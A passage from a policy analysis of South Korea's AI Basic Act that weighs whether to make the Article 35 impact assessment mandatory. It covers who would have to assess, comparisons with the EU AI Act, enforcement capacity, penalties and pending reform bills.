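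Park would accept some mandatory assessments but would move the duty from developers to deployers, arguing that a company with no contact with the people affected can only imagine how the system will be used. To limit the burden on industry, the duty could at first cover only public bodies. From 28 February 2027, a separate law on the use of AI and data in public administration will require public bodies that deploy AI to assess its impact, and Park suggests aligning the AI Basic Act with it. This approach is similar to the 30 civil society groups' proposal on public procurement.

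Park has a stake in this debate. The science ministry funded the research, and Park belongs to the presidential council on AI strategy, which has told the ministry to amend the Act. The council's instructions, which include simplifying record-keeping and removing overlapping regulation, are based on a draft by a subcommittee that Park chaired.

### Uncertainty about who is covered

Companies also complain that they cannot tell whether the Act applies to them. The Korea Internet Corporations Association said in its 2024 paper that the definition of high-impact AI contained no concrete standards, so developers could not judge early whether their products would qualify. The ministry has since published guidance with examples, which partly resolves the complaint.

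The Korea Economic Association, which represents the country's large companies, sent the ministry 19 proposals in October 2026. Park Dong-hae (2026) reports in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that AI for internal use came first among them. Many companies now build AI for their own staff and share it with affiliates. Because each affiliate is a separate legal person, a company that shares a tool within its group may look like a supplier. The association wants the ministry to treat such tools as internal, provided they are not high-impact and the group meets security requirements.

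Drug companies have a similar problem. The ministry's guidance excludes AI for research and development from the high-impact duties, but the companies cannot tell whether this exclusion covers software that searches for new drugs or predicts toxicity. The association asked for explicit examples and a single office where companies could get the views of both the health ministry and the drug safety authority.

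The lawyer Kang Ji-won described similar doubts in finance and employment at a seminar on 16 November 2026 (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*). Kang said it was unclear whether setting insurance premiums or investing automatically counted as high-impact, or how to treat personnel decisions other than hiring. Having a human make the decision does not settle the matter, because someone then has to work out how far the AI's score influenced the result. Kang said that companies should manage their risks from the planning stage despite this uncertainty, and that some are considering their own "medium-risk" category for products that could harm consumers without being high-impact.

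Uncertainty about which AI counts as high-impact is a better reason to clarify the Act than to keep the assessment voluntary. The same unclear boundary already determines who must comply with Article 34, and a company can ask the ministry for a ruling. Still, if the assessment also became mandatory, a wrong guess would have worse consequences for a company. CCIA proposed two remedies for the existing duties that would also work for a new one. The ministry could rule on clear cases faster, for instance within 15 days, and a company that reasonably believed its product was not high-impact could be exempt from liability for the period before the ministry ruled otherwise.

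### Publishing the details

The Korea Economic Association also objects to the rule that operators must post the main points of their Article 34 measures. It argues that companies can publish little of use because much of the content is core technology. CCIA made a similar objection in 2025. It wanted to protect commercially sensitive and security information as well as trade secrets, but accepted that regulators could review risk documents in confidence.

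Neither is an objection to impact assessments, which operators do not have to publish. But both groups would probably resist a mandatory assessment more strongly if operators had to publish it in full. Filing it confidentially with a regulator would meet much of their concern, though applicants and journalists would still not see the results.

Instead of publication, the Korea Economic Association wants the law to require developers to share information about risk management, explanations and user protection with the businesses that use their AI. At present, developers only have to make an effort to cooperate, and the association says its members struggle to get what they need. This weakens the general case for duties of effort, because even large companies find them inadequate when they depend on someone else's information. Requiring developers to share information would also make impact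 assessments easier, since a business cannot properly assess a system that the developer won't explain.

### Paperwork and measurable results

Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025) criticize assessment as a method most directly in *통합적 접근의 명암*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They argue that procedural duties such as self-assessment, documentation and risk reporting add administrative work without making companies more accountable, because a company can complete every form and still sell a system that performs badly.

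ITIF would therefore replace Articles 33 to 35. Each ministry would set measurable goals for AI in its own field, and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science, the national measurement institute, would design tests of whether systems met them. Kim and Omaar overstate Article 35 when they describe the present articles as making self-assessment mandatory, so their criticism actually applies to the kind of rule that campaigners want.

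Assessments could become empty paperwork, but ITIF published its critique four months before the Act took effect, so it could not draw on experience with Korean assessments. Its alternative also works better for some harms than others. A ministry can set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic system. It could also compare how often a hiring tool rejects men and women, if employers supplied the data. A numerical limit on unjustified intrusions into an applicant's private life would be much harder to set.

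Somebody also has to decide what to measure, and an assessment can help. The decree already calls for operators to name the indicators they use. A law could require an assessment first and test results later, so ITIF's objection supports a better-designed duty at least as much as it supports having no duty.

### Timing and competitiveness

The Korea Internet Corporations Association warned that Korea was adopting European-style restrictions while the United States and Japan left companies more freedom, and that this could widen the technological gap. On timing, Park notes that Canada's AI bill, which influenced the Korean one, lapsed in January 2025, and that in November of that year the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months.

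None of this shows how much a mandatory assessment would hurt Korean companies. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer AI in Korea, so they would have the same duty there, although the ministry may find it harder to enforce abroad. Delay is the more likely disadvantage, since a Korean start-up would have to finish an assessment before launching at home while a rival elsewhere was already selling.

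A more specific reason to wait is that the form of the assessment may change. The ministry has said it will revise its guideline once the EU issues a template for fundamental rights assessments, so that companies can use an assessment done under one for the other. If the Assembly made the present version compulsory, companies might have to redo their procedures soon afterwards. The Assembly could avoid this by passing the duty now with a later start date.

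In April 2025 the lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a introduced a bill to postpone enforcement of the Act by three years, but the bill did not win enough support in committee. The Human Rights Commission objected to postponement that September.

Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, is more cautious than either side. At the seminar in November 2026, Jeong advised lawmakers to assess whether a rule would reduce the risk and what burden it would place on companies and society before adding it, rather than act merely because someone expects a problem. Jeong was talking about new AI rules in general, not Article 35, and also said the Act does too little to compensate people harmed by AI.

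To apply this advice to Article 35, the ministry would have to estimate the benefits as well as the costs. It would need to know how many products are high-impact, how long an assessment takes and how often one leads a company to change its product. Companies that have already done assessments could supply some of those figures.

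## What a mandatory rule would have to settle

The National Assembly could make the impact assessment compulsory by changing a few words in Article 35, but a bank or hospital that uses AI might still not count as an operator. The Assembly would also have to decide which systems and organisations to cover, who reads the assessment, and what happens to a company that skips the assessment or does it badly.

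### Who has to assess

The Act's operators include developers and businesses that use a developer's AI to offer products or services. Park writes that the second group had seemed to be what EU law calls deployers. The science ministry, worried about burdening every industry, instead emphasized the word "provide". Its guideline on high-impact AI excludes companies that use AI internally to develop what their own business needs, and companies that sell the results of AI rather than the AI itself.

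Suppose a developer makes a hiring tool, a start-up resells it, and an employer uses it to choose between applicants. EU law places the main duties on the developer and the employer, and it protects the applicant. Under Korean law, as the ministry reads it, the developer and the start-up are operators, and the employer is a user they have to protect.

The ministry's guideline does not bind the courts. Park argues, based on the Act's wording and its European model, that the second kind of operator means deployers. If the Assembly made the assessment mandatory without changing the current definitions, a vendor could therefore refuse to do one and argue in court that the duty belonged to its customer.

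There is a wider gap in lending. In a November 2026 talk reported by Kim Dong-won, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a financial company that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The company could argue that it provides its customers with loans, not AI, and so is neither a developer that provides AI nor a business that uses a developer's AI. Kang said that the law's wording allows this argument and that lawmakers should rule it out, but did not say that the law exempts such a lender.

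The argument is fairly good on the present text. The ministry's guideline leaves out the results of AI, and a loan decision looks like one. Even Park's reading of the Act may not cover this lender, because the definition refers to AI that a developer has provided, and this lender has no outside developer. Yet the guideline also treats some loan screening as high-impact where AI significantly affects the outcome, so the system could be high-impact without anyone having duties for it.

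For a bank, a mandatory Article 35 would work out roughly as follows on the ministry's reading:

| How the bank uses AI | Who would have to assess |
|---|---|
| It screens applications with a model it built itself | Possibly nobody |
| It screens applications with a vendor's software | The vendor |
| It gives customers an AI loan service to use directly | Probably the bank |
| It licenses its own model to other lenders | The bank, as the developer |

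In the first case, the applicant may not even learn that AI was involved, because the duty to give notice also applies only to those who provide AI.

The Assembly could close the gap by widening the definition of an operator to include any organisation that uses high-impact AI to make decisions about others. That would also bring every bank, hospital and employer that does so under Articles 31, 33 and 34, a much larger change than making one assessment compulsory. A narrower amendment could name deployers in Article 35 alone. The Korea Economic Association's request to leave internal tools out of the Act would not conflict with either amendment, since it covers only tools that are not high-impact.

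A third option is to divide the work between developer and deployer. The developer would assess what it controls, such as the training data and the known error rates. The deployer would assess the setting, including who applies for loans at the bank, what staff do with the score, and how a rejected applicant can object. Park would put the assessment on deployers alone, but Park's own principle for dividing responsibility supports splitting it. Under that principle, where developers lose control of how others use their systems, the law should find whoever can prevent the problem at the least cost. That is usually the developer for a biased training set and the bank for a careless lending procedure. Dividing the work would cost more in total, and it would succeed only if developers had to share the information that deployers need.

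### Which systems and organisations

A duty on all high-impact AI would treat a private lender and a city government alike. But the number of products it reached would depend on the ministry's guideline, which in hiring covers only fully automated systems. By Park's summary, the guideline also covers:

- health services, where medical staff cannot actively intervene
- medical devices, only in the highest risk class
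- school assessment, including level tests, pupil records and exams

The ministry can change these criteria without a vote in the Assembly. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported in *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* that by September 2026 the ministry had begun revising the guideline to make the criteria more specific. If lawmakers want a compulsory assessment to cover cases such as hiring tools whose rankings a recruiter approves, they would do better to write that into the Act.

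Limiting the duty to public bodies would be cheaper but would add little, because the separate law on AI in public administration will already require them to carry out assessments from February 2027. A second public-sector duty in the AI Basic Act would be useful mainly if it set a higher standard or made the two assessments consistent. That leaves open how far the duty should extend into the private sector.

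Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from only three groups of deployers: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to set prices for life and health insurance. It exempts AI used in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply.

Deployers must assess a system before they first use it. They have to describe:

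- the process in which they will use it
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how they will handle complaints

In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or on one done by the system's provider. It must update the assessment when the facts change. If it has already done a data protection impact assessment, the new assessment only has to complement that one. These rules address part of the Korean complaint about duplicate paperwork.

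| | EU AI Act, Article 27 | AI Basic Act, Article 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Some deployers | AI business operators |
| Strength of the duty | Obligation | Duty to endeavour |
| When | Before first use | Before offering the product or service |
| Who receives the result | The market surveillance authority | Nobody, though a public buyer may ask for it |
| In application | From December 2027 | Since 22 January 2026 |

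The European rule would cover one of the two Korean examples, Kang's lender, because a company that uses an AI system counts as its deployer even if it also built the system. It would not cover an ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants. Under Article 26, that employer would have to tell applicants about the AI, but it would not have to assess the effect on their rights. Korean campaigners who want assessments of private hiring tools are therefore asking for more than the EU requires of employers.

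Europe also has no results to learn from yet. Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but, as Lee Kwang-wook notes, the EU has since postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027. If the Assembly copied the European list of deployers now, it would adopt a rule that nobody has yet had to follow.

Korea has a longer record with privacy impact assessments. Article 33 of the Personal Information Protection Act requires public bodies to carry one out for large collections of personal data, such as those covering at least a million people, or 50,000 if the data are sensitive. An assessor designated by the data protection authority conducts the assessment, and the public body submits the result to the authority. Private companies must only "actively endeavour" to carry out an assessment. The Assembly used much the same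 soft duty in Article 35 of the AI Basic Act, but did not include a binding one for public bodies.

A numerical threshold is easier to apply than a judgment about seriousness, but it suits AI less well because a system that ranks only 300 applicants for a hospital post can seriously harm each of them. Privacy assessments also focus on how an organisation collects, stores and shares data, so they can miss a lender that protects its data but refuses loans unfairly. The number of assessments that public bodies file measures compliance but not quality. To judge whether the privacy model is worth copying, lawmakers would need to know how often an assessment led a public body to change its plans, and whether assessors who depend on public bodies for work report serious faults.

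### Who checks, and who can read the result

The state has few people to review assessments. Eight people at the National Information Society Agency handle high-impact AI alongside other posts. If each spent the planned 30 per cent of their time on it, they would amount to 2.4 full-time staff. Choi reported that when lawmakers raised the point at the parliamentary audit, the agency's head, Kim Hyung-chul, accepted that staffing had fallen short and said he would consider adding people.

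Responsibility is also split among three bodies. The ministry assigned the guideline on what counts as high-impact AI to this agency, the one on operators' duties to the Telecommunications Technology Association, and the one on impact assessments to the Korea Information Society Development Institute. A mandatory rule would have to name one body to receive assessments and give it staff.

Self-assessment with no filing would cost the least, and it is close to what Korea has now. A company that skipped the assessment would break the law, but the ministry would find out only if it investigated. If companies had to file a short notice listing the product, the date, the groups affected and the main risks, the ministry could at least count the assessments and choose a sample to read in full, which even a small team could manage.

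Outside review would catch more problems. The ministry could require it for every system, as privacy law does for large public databases, or only for systems that pose the gravest risks. The Business Software Alliance warns that there is a shortage of qualified auditors, which is a good reason not to begin with every system. If the company chooses and pays the reviewer, the reviewer has some reason to be lenient. Having a public body assign reviewers at random would reduce that problem, but it would require administrative capacity that the state now lacks.

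Unlike the ministry, the Human Rights Commission has expertise in rights and is not responsible for promoting the AI industry. It could review a sample of assessments and publish its opinions, or approve the template that companies use. But while its founding law lets it investigate a range of rights violations by the state, its complaint procedure for the private sector covers mainly discrimination. It could take up a lender's bias against older applicants more easily than the lender's intrusion into their private lives. Unless the Assembly gave it new powers, it could recommend that a company change its product but not require it to.

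Full publication would help applicants and journalists most, but it would give companies a reason to write as little as possible. In the EU, deployers send their results to the authority, and deployers that are public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Korea could likewise publish a summary and keep the full text confidential, since operators already post the main points of their Article 34 measures.

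### What follows from a missing or poor assessment

Because Article 35 carries no penalty, changing only its verb would let a company break a binding rule at no direct cost.

A fine is a suitable penalty for failing to produce an assessment, because the breach is easy to prove. The Act's present ceiling of 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, would matter little to a large bank, though it could hurt a start-up. A poor assessment is harder to punish with a fine. The decree lists seven things an assessment must contain, so an official can check whether any are missing, but the list sets no standard for how thoroughly a company must look for harm. Heavy fines for what an assessment reveals would also be a mistake, because companies would then record fewer risks.

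Corrective orders deal better with poor work. If a lender's assessment overlooked applicants with no credit history, the ministry could order the lender to redo that part and fine it if it refused. The Act already enforces Article 34 this way. Officials would have to read the assessment and understand the product, so these orders would be of little use without more staff. In urgent cases the ministry could order a company to suspend the product, but that seems excessive when an assessment is late and nothing suggests that the product is dangerous.

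The Assembly could also turn the procurement preference into a condition, so that state bodies could not buy unassessed high-impact AI. This would need few inspectors, because the buyer would check the paperwork before signing. For a vendor that relies on state contracts, losing one could cost far more than the maximum fine. The condition would not affect Kang's lender, which sells nothing to the state. Buyers would also need the power to reject a plainly inadequate assessment, or vendors would fill in the form just to qualify.

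The EU has not settled how to penalise a missing rights assessment either. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for deployers that breach Article 26, but its list of breaches omits Article 27, which requires the assessment. The Act largely leaves those penalties to the member states.

Any sanction will matter little during the grace period, because the ministry has said it will investigate only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses, until the period ends. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo reminds companies that the government has suspended only the penalties, so their duties still apply. A mandatory assessment would need its own start date, late enough for companies to prepare and for the ministry to hire reviewers.

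### Where reform stands

The presidential council on AI strategy set out its instruction to amend the Act in Item 34 of its AI action plan, which it released in final form on 25 February 2026. Item 34 criticises the regulatory provisions for lacking "clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". According to Park, it asks for four changes to the statute:

- protecting affected persons instead of users
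- dividing duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers
- defining how far developers answer for what others do with their AI
- improving the transparency rules

None of them would make the assessment compulsory. But the first two would largely settle who should assess. They would also weaken one argument for a separate duty, because Article 35 would no longer be the only provision centred on affected persons. Park is unsure how much of this the ministry will put into its bill.

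On 6 November 2026 the council adopted principles for all AI legislation because lawmakers had proposed so many bills. In about 29 months they had proposed 477 that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* that, under the principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, with exceptions for fields such as defence. Rules for companies should clarify existing standards rather than add duties. The council would still legislate quickly if the misuse of AI created a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law could not handle.

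These principles make the AI Basic Act the natural place for a binding assessment, but they also count against adopting one. Turning companies' existing duty to make an effort into an obligation is plainly more than a clarification, though a supporter could call it one. The exception for dangers to fundamental rights also fits poorly, because it applies once a risk has become real, whereas an assessment is meant to find harm before it happens. The exception also refers to misuse, and a lender that relies on a biased model may be using it exactly as intended. The council's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, described the aim as rules that companies can predict and that reassure the public, which leaves room for either adopting or rejecting a binding assessment.

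The government next signalled publicly that it leaned towards business. On 16 November, a ZDNet Korea headline reported that the government would revise the Act to support corporate innovation.

Ahn counted nine amending bills up to 3 August 2026 and reports that none would change the duty in Article 35. Seven had gone to the Assembly's science and ICT committee, and two were still in public notice. Chae Hyun-il's bill comes closest to a compulsory advance check. It would require public bodies to carry out a security review before they use AI, but the review concerns data leaks and access to systems, not discrimination or other effects on rights.

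Besides Jeon Jong-deok's bill on AI that manages workers, one other bill could still change what assessments cover. It would add children and adolescents to the groups the Act treats as vulnerable with regard to AI. An amendment to Article 35 now requires assessments to reflect the characteristics of such groups, so operators that carry out an assessment would probably have to consider children specifically.

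Lawmakers have created firm obligations elsewhere in the Act. In *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*, Lee Kyung-tae (2026) reported in October that an amendment had passed requiring training data built through government projects to be shared on AI Hub, a public platform.
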